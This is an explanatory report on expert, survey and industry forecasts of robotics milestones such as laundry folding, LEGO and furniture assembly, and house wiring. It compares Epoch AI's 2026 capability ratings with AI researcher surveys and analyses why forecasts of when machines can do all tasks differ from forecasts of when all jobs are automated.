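# Forecasts of robotics milestones by experts, surveys and forecasting platforms

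## What a robotics forecast says, and what robots can do in 2026

A robotics forecast is an estimate of when a machine will do a physical task, such as folding laundry or assembling a bookcase. AI researchers have given such estimates in surveys, and engineers have written them into national roadmaps. Amateur and professional forecasters post them on prediction platforms, and heads of robot companies announce them to customers and investors. Forecasts for what sounds like the same ability can differ widely, partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they have different events in mind.

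*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act on the world. Most of the forecasts concern manipulation, which means handling objects with hands or grippers. Manipulation requires more precision than moving around. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), but it cannot grasp a glass with an error of that size. Objects also move and change shape when a robot touches them, and a pillow responds quite differently from a glass of water.

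A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into movements. Most factory robots follow a fixed script, such as welding the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Most recent results in manipulation rely on a neural network that a company first trains on broad data and then adjusts with examples of the specific task. One common kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. People often produce the task examples by steering the robot by remote control, which is slow. The start-up Physical Intelligence used 176 successful runs, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded episodes, while a large language model learns from trillions of words and word fragments.

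Transfer is a robot's ability to succeed with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in its training. Physical Intelligence, in *π0.5* (2025), called this generalization and described it as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. A factory can keep a robot's surroundings stable, but people buy new pans and duvets for their homes and don't want to retrain a robot each time. Epoch AI advises people watching robot videos to assume no transfer unless the company explicitly shows it.

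### Five events, and how far laundry has come

Someone who predicts that robots will fold laundry by 2030 may mean a first demonstration, reliable performance in a laboratory, feasibility, sale to the public, or wide use.

A first demonstration needs only one success, under whatever conditions suit the machine. Laundry robots reached this point years ago, and early companies tried to go straight from demonstrations to retail products. A Japanese firm launched a folding machine called Laundroid at $16,000 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. A rival, FoldiMate, appeared several times at the electronics fair CES but never delivered a product. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the laundry start-ups, attributes these failures to high cost and poor reliability.

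Reliable performance in a laboratory means a high success rate over many attempts. In figures Epoch AI collected, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help.

A task is feasible once a machine could do it, whether or not anyone sells or uses such a machine. Feasibility is the hardest of the five events to observe, and for laundry it depends on the items. Folding towels is feasible. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry, where a robot from the start-up Gobano folded white towels with 99.5% success and 68% of a human worker's output. Folding a family's mixed wash is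 more doubtful, because Epoch AI found that a robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

Companies have begun taking orders for home robots. Weave Robotics opened preorders in July 2026 for Isaac 1, which does laundry, makes beds and tidies, at $7,999 or $449 a month (PYMNTS, *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026). *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) lists 1X's humanoid, NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with a refundable $200 deposit. NEO's owners can book a remote expert to supervise chores the robot does not know. Forecasters who predict when home robots will go on sale therefore have to decide whether preorders count and whether the robot must work without human help.

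Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are widely used, with a combined market of about $10 billion. Laundry robots are not, and in December 2026 DeGeurin still described those on sale as products for early adopters.

Years can pass between the first video of a robot doing a task and the first dependable product that does it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote in 2024 that deployed robots rarely use a technology less than ten years after its laboratory demonstration. Two forecasters who agree on how robots will progress at doing laundry could therefore give dates a decade apart if one is forecasting the first video and the other the first dependable product.

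### Median dates, fixed years and measurable events

Forecasters usually give either a median date, the year by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened, or a probability for a fixed year, such as 30% by 2030. Both are points on the same curve, F(t), the probability that the event has happened by year t. The median date is the year when F(t) reaches 0.5, and a forecast of 30% by 2030 means that F(2030) = 0.3.

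A forecast's median date does not determine the probabilities it gives for other dates. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in each following year if it has not happened already. The probability that it has happened after n years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50% in the seventh year, so the median date is 2033. A second forecaster also gives a median of 2033, but is certain that the event will happen between 2031 and 2035. The first forecaster gives a 19% chance that it will happen by the end of 2028, while the second gives zero. The first also gives a 25% chance that it will not have happened by the end of 2039.

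A median date gives even odds that the event will happen later, so the forecaster may still have been right if the date passes without it. A long list of median dates is better evidence than one. If twenty have passed and only two of the events have happened, the forecaster was probably too optimistic, unless all twenty events depended on the same breakthrough.

Scoring of this kind requires an event that outsiders can check. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) does not define one. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that a first generation of "universal robots" would appear in about 2000–2010. They would climb stairs safely and "manipulate most objects", and some would clean bathrooms or cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. On any ordinary reading, the decade ended without such robots. But Moravec did not say how many objects count as "most", or whether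 cleaning one bathroom in a laboratory would be enough. He also gave no success rate or number of machines, so there is no agreed way to measure how far off the forecast was.

Epoch AI's test for furniture assembly is much more precise, so people who disagree about the future of robots could still agree on whether a robot had passed it. The robot must build a piece comparable to IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table, without having trained on that model of furniture, and take at most four times as long as an average person. The finished piece must be sound enough for normal use.

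### Moravec's observation

In the same essay, Moravec observed that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse, an idea that has shaped expectations about robots ever since. He concluded that, in an absolute sense, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers whose programs could already reason about as well as college freshmen. The robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, but the best machine roboticists could build to move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

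Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain are efficiently organized for it. Abstract thought may be less than a hundred thousand years old. People are not very good at it, but they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived. By his rough estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

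Moravec's observation needs some adjustment today. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has, while Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can remains very difficult. Both tasks are physical, so what is hard for robots depends more on contact with things that move and bend than on whether a task is mental or physical. Moravec also expected a computer capable of a billion operations per second to be enough for the first universal robots. Ordinary computers exceeded that speed long ago, but universal robots have not appeared, which suggests that the shortage of training data matters more than he thought.

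Tasks that are hard for robots can later come within reach. In 2024, Physical Intelligence's *π0* still used shirt-folding as its example of a problem that is harder for AI than chess or drug discovery. Two years later, Understanding AI called shirt-folding mundane.

### Epoch AI's ratings of February 2026

Outsiders find it hard to judge which robots are good. Companies choose and edit their own videos, and there is no robotic equivalent of the live public rankings for chatbots, as It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. The most useful yardstick is *Where Autonomy Works*, by Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain, which Epoch AI published on February 10, 2026. They defined a set of tasks, took the best robot of any shape for each, and placed the task on a five-level scale:

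- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the work in real places, but in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the work commercially and have proven their economic value.

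The scale runs roughly from first demonstration to commercial use, with no separate step for feasibility. Each rating depends on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost (including operating constraints), and transfer.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Move items of varying weight and fragility with over 99% reliability | Production deployment |
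| Laundry | Fold T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters, at no less than a tenth of human speed | Validated in lab |
| Tidying | Put a bedroom in order and make the bed | Validated in lab |
| Kitchen cleaning | Load and start the dishwasher, put clean items away, clear debris from surfaces | Significant limits in lab |
| PC cabling | Connect three types of cable on a desktop computer, including inside the case, so that it boots | Significant limits in lab |
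| Cooking | Make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn similar recipes from under ten demonstrations | Early research stage |
| IKEA assembly | Build an unfamiliar piece of furniture in at most four times human time | Early research stage |

Of these tasks, robots do best at warehouse picking, because the owner can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in a zone without people and calls for a human when it can't manage an item. Robots do worst at furniture assembly. The closest example Epoch AI found was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. Zippy, a pair of robot arms, cooks meat for professional chefs, but people peel and cut the ingredients first.

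For tasks in the middle of the table, robots can do parts of the task but not all of it. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, has shown one loading a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting the wash, though the load included no small cutlery. No robot has attempted the full cabling task. Robots have plugged in easy-to-reach connectors, and the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that insert connectors on flexible cables, but the inside of a computer case is cramped and hard to see into.

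Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Epoch AI does not regard this as the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day or fold laundry while its owner is out. In a home, price matters more than speed. Epoch AI estimates that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90% reliability would open a large consumer market even at about $20,000, but the Figure robot in its comparison costs $130,000.

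Epoch AI sees transfer as the main bottleneck, and the gap between simulated and real settings fits that view. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, compared with 12% on real household tasks.

### Later results from 2026

Laundry has the strongest case for a higher rating. Towel folding is not enough to justify one, because DYNA's robots were already doing it commercially before February and Epoch AI had discounted such uniform items. Transfer between robots has improved. Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.7* (2026) that a new robot folded laundry even though the company had no folding data for that machine. Weave and 1X planned to start deliveries to homes late in 2026. If Isaac 1 folds ordinary clothes for paying households, laundry will meet the definition of a pilot deployment, but evidence on reliability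 is still limited. In tests of Weave's robots with Physical Intelligence's models, adding Weave's own data to the training halved the number of interventions per load but did not eliminate them. In August, some home robots still needed several minutes per garment and could fail on unfamiliar types of clothing.

On September 17, Figure published the results of a tidying test, which is better evidence than a demonstration. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had humanoids running its new model, Helix 2.5, tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had learned these tasks elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in the test homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots. Under the rules described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, all 13 to 15 toys had to reach the basket, there was no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a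 person meant failure. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour had a 9% success rate.

This is stronger evidence of transfer than Epoch AI had in February. But 56% reliability is far below what a household would tolerate, and the robots are still slow. In one demonstration, four towels took over five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Figure also ran the test itself, without customers. Tidying therefore still belongs at "validated in lab". The 56% does not contradict the AI Index's 12%, since Figure tested three tasks it had specifically trained its robots to do.

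Robots have made some new progress on individual cooking tasks. The maker of a robot called Taku lists chopping vegetables among its abilities, ABC News reported in *Meet Taku* (2026), but that is much less than completing a recipe, let alone learning new ones.

Furniture assembly shows how far a first demonstration can be from a useful ability. In April 2018 a robot at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore put together an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, as Axios reported in *Robot builds IKEA chair, almost autonomously* (2018). It built only the frame, and IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Continue Attempting to Master Ikea Furniture Assembly* said it did so "autonomously(ish)". NTU Singapore says the team coded algorithms to help the robot with the chair, whereas Epoch AI's test requires a furniture model the robot has not trained on. *Robot, make me a chair* (Zewe, 2026) describes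 a newer system, from MIT and elsewhere, that assembles a chair in response to a typed request. The system is an advance in turning words into a design, but it doesn't show whether a robot could open an unfamiliar flat-pack box and use the screws and tools. As of 2026, IKEA assembly is still at the lowest level of the scale.

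## Laundry, LEGO, house wiring and a 5 km race in surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led three large surveys of AI researchers with recent conference papers about when machines will be able to do various tasks. Four of the tasks are physical: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, winning a 5 km race and wiring a house. Most of the others are mental, from computer games to mathematics, so readers can compare the same group's forecasts for both kinds of task, made under the same rules.

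*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covered the two later waves, with 738 respondents in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Respondents in every wave estimated when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before anyone has tried it.

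| Task | Wording | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 5.6 years (start of 2022) | Within ten years |
| LEGO | "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with "non-specialized robotics hardware" | 8.4 years (late 2024) | Within ten years |
| Race | "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with a "bipedal robot body" | 11.8 years (spring 2028) | Within ten years |
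| House wiring | After a one-sentence description and the information a human would get, "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans" | Not asked | 17 years (2040) |

The journal paper shows the 2022 and 2023 dates for laundry, LEGO and the race only as points on a chart. All three 2023 dates are before the end of 2033. The wiring figure comes from the paper's first version, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The laundry date must have moved later between 2016 and 2022, since the original date had passed by the time the 2022 survey opened. This was typical, as the dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016.

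Some of the four questions set stricter requirements than others. The laundry robot must match a shop employee on quality and speed, but the question doesn't specify which garments it must fold. The LEGO robot must be able to build any set, including models with thousands of small parts, and a machine built specially for LEGO would not count. The running robot must have two legs, but the question doesn't prohibit a person from steering it. Only the wiring question explicitly rules out human help.

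### From three answers to one date

Each respondent estimated dates for only some of the tasks. In 2023, each person received four randomly chosen tasks out of 39, which produced about 250 estimates per task. The 2016 samples were much smaller, with 30 people giving estimates for laundry, 35 for LEGO and 28 for the race.

Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each task. Half saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the number of years for each. The other half saw 10, 20 and 50 years and filled in the probabilities. The second format produces later forecasts, and the researchers pooled the answers from both.

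The next step was to turn each person's three points into a smooth curve. The researchers used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero, rises, and levels off at 100%. It has two parameters, a shape k that controls how the curve bends and a scale θ that stretches it along the time axis:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. When k = 2, the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ). The researchers chose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three points. They then averaged all the curves, year by year. The median date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

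Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, answer the laundry question. Curves with k = 2 fit all three sets of answers closely.

| Respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Fitted θ | Probability by year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 14 | 3.6 | 85% |
| Ben | 3 | 10 | 23 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Chloe | 16 | 50 | 116 | 29.8 | 6% |

The average of 85%, 60% and 6% is about 50%, so the group's median date is 12 years away. The plain average of their three median dates is 22 years away, because Chloe's median of 50 years raises it.

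If Chloe instead answers "never", her curve stays at practically zero, because in 2023 the researchers recorded such answers as 100 million years. The average of the three curves still reaches 50% in just under 13 years, but it cannot rise above two-thirds on any relevant timescale, so the group no longer has a meaningful 90% date. A median date may not reveal that a minority think a task will take a century or will never be possible.

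In the 2016 survey, 14 people estimated the number of years until AI had a 50% chance of reaching the laundry milestone. Their answers ranged from 1 year to 100, though the middle half were between 3 and about 9.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a separate survey in autumn 2019 and used 296 responses for the forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They kept the laundry and LEGO tasks, left out the race, and added a robot that assembles an IKEA chair faster than the median human, using the standard manual. They asked when someone would have achieved each task and made the result public, which is easier for outsiders to check than when the task became feasible. The LEGO task became easier in one respect because the robot could now use specialized hardware.

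Zhang and colleagues also combined answers differently. Like Grace's team, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but they then drew a single curve from the median k and the median θ. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, this gives Ben's curve, so Chloe's doubts have almost no effect on the result. The 50% date moves from 12 years to 10, and the 90% date from about 73 years to 23. They chose this method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to outliers, but they noted that it produces steeper curves. They also noted that a gamma curve always ends at 100%, even if some respondents think the event may never happen.

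Few people answered each question. In the main sample, 19 people answered the laundry question in years and 17 answered in probabilities. Among the answers in years, the median for a 50% chance was ten years (autumn 2029) and the mean was 6.9 years (summer 2026). For LEGO, the median of 17 answers was nine years and the mean was 12.9, but one person had answered 100 years. Without that answer, the mean would have been about 7.5. With samples this small, differences of two or three years between surveys are weak evidence that researchers' views have changed.

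The team also contacted the 2016 respondents again, which could have shown whether individuals revised their forecasts, but only five of them gave a new date for the laundry milestone.

### Robots before mathematicians

In 2016 the respondents expected machines to manage physical tasks well before difficult mental ones. They gave dates of 2022 for laundry, 2024 for LEGO and 2028 for the 5 km race, compared with 2049 for writing a bestselling novel, 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and 2059 for routinely proving theorems fit for top journals. Moravec's observation would suggest the opposite order. The researchers seem to have applied the human order of difficulty to machines, since a shop employee learns to fold shirts in a day but very few people can prove a publishable theorem.

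The people who gave probabilities in 2016 had to give one for ten years ahead, which is now. Zhang and colleagues published these answers for a selection of the tasks:

| Task | Average probability by 2026, given in 2016 | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 58% | 16 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 56% | 22 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 36% | 22 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 19% | 12 |
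| Match the best Putnam entrants | 17% | 27 |
| Prove theorems for top journals | 17% | 15 |

On average, the researchers thought a laundry robot was more than three times as likely by 2026 as a machine that could match the best young mathematicians. Language models have been writing good school essays for years, and in 2026 AI systems settled research problems much harder than anything in the Putnam. Robots still cannot fold clothes as fast as a shop employee. A forecast of 50% would have been closer to the truth than the researchers' average on each of the laundry, essay and Putnam questions.

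The first milestones achieved were also mental tasks. Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by January 2022, beating professional players at poker and at a set of Atari video games. The 2016 forecasts implied about four by that date, with a plausible range of one to seven. Two was within that range, so a count of this kind would not have shown that the respondents were too optimistic about robots in particular.

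By 2023, the forecasts for physical and intellectual tasks had moved closer together. In the chart by Grace and colleagues, laundry comes shortly before the bestselling novel, followed by LEGO, the Putnam and the race, all within ten years. The forecast date for the Putnam had become about two decades earlier since 2016, while the date for laundry had become later.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

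ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average. To check which changes were larger than chance would produce, Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which discards a share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest, so that a few answers of "1,000 years" cannot decide the result. They applied the test to respondents who had filled in years, using the number each gave for a 50% probability.

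| Task | Change from 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel | 6.06 years earlier | 2.42 to 9.70 earlier | .004 |
| 5 km race | 3.54 years earlier | 0.29 to 6.80 earlier | .036 |
| Laundry | 0.67 years earlier | 3.36 later to 4.69 earlier | .71 |
| LEGO | 0.44 years later | 2.60 later to 1.72 earlier | .69 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two groups held the same views. There is no evidence that opinion changed on laundry or LEGO, though the intervals are wide enough to allow a change of a year or two in either direction. The change for the novel is hard to explain by chance. The evidence of a change for the race is weaker, because it is one of 39 such comparisons, and about two of those would fall below .05 by chance alone.

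Respondents answered in years from the day of the survey, and the two waves were about fourteen months apart. Someone who expected laundry robots in 2030 both times would therefore have given an answer more than a year shorter in 2023. The published table does not show whether the researchers corrected for this. If they did not, the expected calendar date for laundry moved slightly later.

The test measures a change in opinion, which can happen without any change in the technology. After a year of striking progress in language models, the forecast date for a novel moved six years earlier, while the dates for the two tasks that require robot hands hardly changed. The respondents apparently didn't expect better chatbots to lead quickly to better robot manipulation. They answered a year before Physical Intelligence released π0, so the 2023 dates don't account for most later developments in general-purpose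 robot models.

### The four tasks in late 2026

**Laundry** is almost five years past the date forecast in 2016. Gobano's robot is slower than a person even on identical towels, and robots can take many times as long as people to do ordinary clothes. They are closer to the standard on quality than on speed. The feasibility rule gives the forecasters some leeway, since a laboratory only has to be within a year of success. But a robot that is many times too slow is probably more than a year away from matching a shop employee across ordinary clothes. The ten-year median from 2019 and the date forecast in 2023 could both still be right.

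The 2016 survey's forecast for **LEGO** was late 2024. Epoch AI did not rate this task, but the most similar tasks it did rate, PC cabling and furniture assembly, are on the two lowest levels of its scale. To build any LEGO set, a robot would have to follow picture instructions through hundreds of steps, pick out small parts and press them together without breaking what it had already built. Robots cannot yet assemble an unfamiliar dressing table, so they are unlikely to manage this, and the forecast date has very probably passed without a robot that can.

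The 2019 survey's forecast for assembling an IKEA chair was more clearly wrong. Twenty people gave a median of 5.5 years for a 50% chance that a robot could do it fully autonomously and faster than the median human. That period ended in spring 2025. In 2026, robots still could not pass even Epoch AI's furniture test, which allows them much more time than the survey did.

**The 5 km race** is not due until 2028, and it looks the most promising of the three tasks from 2016. The fastest men run 5 km on the road in about 12 minutes 50 seconds, or 15.4 seconds per 100 metres. A robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing in 2026, so top speed is no longer the obstacle. A sprint does not test whether the battery lasts, whether the motors overheat or whether the robot stays upright on corners and uneven roads. A half-marathon through streets would be a better test, and a robot that finished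 one in under 54 minutes would have kept up a record 5 km pace for more than four times the distance. Running requires no grasping, which may be why it has advanced so much faster than laundry or LEGO.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported a median forecast of 17 years for **house wiring**, which means 2040. The medians were 22 years for proving theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents thus expected a robot electrician about ten years before a machine that could solve such a problem, but wiring's place in this order already looks doubtful.

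In the mathematics question, the machine has to solve one problem from a list of long-standing ones "without more input from humans", so a proof guided by a mathematician would not count. It need not be a Millennium Prize problem, since the survey named those only as an example. AI has advanced far more quickly in mathematics than in handling cables, so it is hard to believe that robots will wire houses ten years before a machine solves such a problem.

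Robots are still far from wiring a house. An electrician wiring a new house must run cable through the frame, mount boxes, strip and join wires, and work on ladders and in corners. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted to fully cable even one desktop computer. The 2040 date may still prove right, since it is fourteen years away.

### Would roboticists have done better?

One objection to these forecasts is that most respondents were machine-learning authors, many of whom may never have worked with a robot. Some of the answers support this objection. In 2019 at least one respondent put the 90% date for laundry at zero years, although no robot had publicly matched a shop employee at the task. The answer may have been a slip, or the respondent may have seen a video of a robot folding laundry without knowing how slow such robots were.

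Grace and colleagues answered the objection in 2017 by citing a survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh had asked roboticists and other AI experts a very similar question about machines outperforming people at every task. The median was 2065 for the roboticists and 2061 for the AI experts, against 2057 for the machine-learning authors. Those dates are close together, but they concern all human tasks at once, so the groups could still disagree by a decade about a single task such as laundry. Grace's team acknowledged that experts might differ on other questions.

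The 2023 survey added researchers who had published at four more venues, including two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. People who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML gave dates for laundry, LEGO and the race that differed from the others' by less than three months, so surveying more of the AI field made almost no difference. But none of the six venues specializes in robotics, so the survey still largely left out the people best placed to correct the dates.

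Respondents were too pessimistic about mathematics and language, in some cases by decades, even though these were closer to their own work. A lack of robotics knowledge cannot explain those errors. Experience with robots does not guarantee caution either, since Moravec was a roboticist and his universal robots did not arrive on time. Roboticists might have given later dates for laundry and LEGO, but these surveys cannot show that they would have.

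## The gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs

Katja Grace's team also asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. They asked one group about every task and another about every job. In 2023 the median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. An obvious guess is that robotics explains this gap of almost seventy years, since many jobs require hands and much of what people associate with AI does not.

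The first wording concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" without help, and do it better and at lower cost than people. In both cases Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Neither definition excludes physical work.

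| Survey | HLMI, 10% date | HLMI, median date | FAOL, 10% date | FAOL, median date | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 (259 responses) | 2036 | 2138 (97 responses) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 (461 responses) | 2050 | 2164 (202 responses) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 (1,714 responses) | 2037 | 2116 (774 responses) | 69 years |

The 2016 counts include responses that the team would have discarded under its later rules.

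Taken literally, the definitions imply the opposite order. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The reverse is less certain, because some tasks are not part of any job. A consistent forecaster would therefore give FAOL a date no later than HLMI's.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the team asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no single respondent had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. But the team assigned participants at random, and the groups are too large for chance to explain a gap this large. The gap also appears in different regions. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put them 74 and 169 years away.

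### Truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers

Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four specific occupations would become fully automatable. The dates from the 2023 survey appear only on a chart, but the chart is sorted by date, so tasks with known dates narrow down the dates of the jobs next to them. Truck driver, for example, falls between two tasks that Grace and colleagues list as 12 years away.

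| Occupation | Median date, 2016 | Median date, 2023 | Change from 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | 0.1 years later | 2.7 later to 2.4 earlier |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Between 2031 and 2035 | 3.5 years earlier | 1.0 to 5.9 earlier |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | 5.9 years earlier | 0.3 to 11.6 earlier |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | After surgeon, before 2116 | 21.8 years earlier | 8.6 to 35.1 earlier |

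As in the comparison of individual tasks, the changes come from respondents who filled in years.

From 2016 to 2023, the forecast dates for truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons all moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. The first three jobs all involve some physical work, while AI research can be done almost entirely at a computer. But among individual tasks, most of those whose dates moved later were computer tasks.

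The 2022 respondents who filled in probabilities gave truck drivers about a 90% chance of being fully automatable within 50 years, retail salespersons about 80% and surgeons about 50%, according to *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) by the market-research firm HolonIQ. The survey asked for the chance that machines could do the whole job, but HolonIQ described the surgeon figure as a projection that half of surgeries and surgeon roles may be automated.

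### Does physical work explain the gap?

In the first version of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues suggested, based on their experience of testing the questions, that people might include physical manipulation when they think about automating occupations but not tasks. If this were the main explanation, 2047 would be roughly the date for a machine that can think as well as a person, and the next 69 years would be the time needed to build machines that can also do the physical work.

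The FAOL group's answers to another question count against this. After the four occupations, respondents named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers using O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and published the five largest categories for 2023:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
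| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The largest of the five categories consists of desk jobs, and none consists of manual trades. Some of the jobs, including surgery, nursing and laboratory work, require working with the hands. But if respondents had mainly been thinking of robots, plumbers and electricians should have been near the top.

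The list is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because O*NET divides manual work among several categories, such as construction, repair and production. Each received no more than 39 answers, but together they could have received more than computing did. The five published categories contain 312 answers, and 774 people answered the FAOL question, so many answers may be missing from the list. The respondents were also computer scientists who had just been asked about AI researchers, which may have led some to name their own profession.

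The dates for the four occupations don't have these problems, and they support the same conclusion. Respondents expected AI researchers to be harder to automate than surgeons, whose work demands some of the finest manipulation of any job. They expected truck drivers and shop assistants to be automatable decades before either. The order seems to follow years of training more than physical difficulty.

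Respondents also gave an early date for a skilled manual task. Their median date for a robot that can wire a new house was 2040, seven years before HLMI and 76 years before FAOL. An electrician's whole job is harder than wiring a new house, since it includes finding faults in old ones, but it is hard to see why machines would need another 76 years to do the rest of the job.

### Question order, disruption and the meaning of "occupation"

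The order of the questions probably pushed the FAOL date later. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), respondents gave dates for the four occupations, then for the last job to be automated, and only then for all occupations. Someone who had just put the automation of AI researchers 60 years away and that of the last job 80 years away would have to put FAOL at least 80 years away to be consistent. The HLMI group had no list of difficult cases to consider, so they were free to give an early date.

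The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this account. Among people who filled in years, the date for the last job moved 32 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 38 years earlier, while the date for HLMI moved only 12 years earlier. But question order cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents already gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI before they reached the question about all occupations.

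Another difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars or other disasters. To see whether this could produce the gap, it helps to have more points on the two curves. Tom Adamczewski reran the original method for AI Impacts. The results, published by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, were:

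| Question | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The rerun puts the FAOL median six years earlier than the published date, which makes no difference here.

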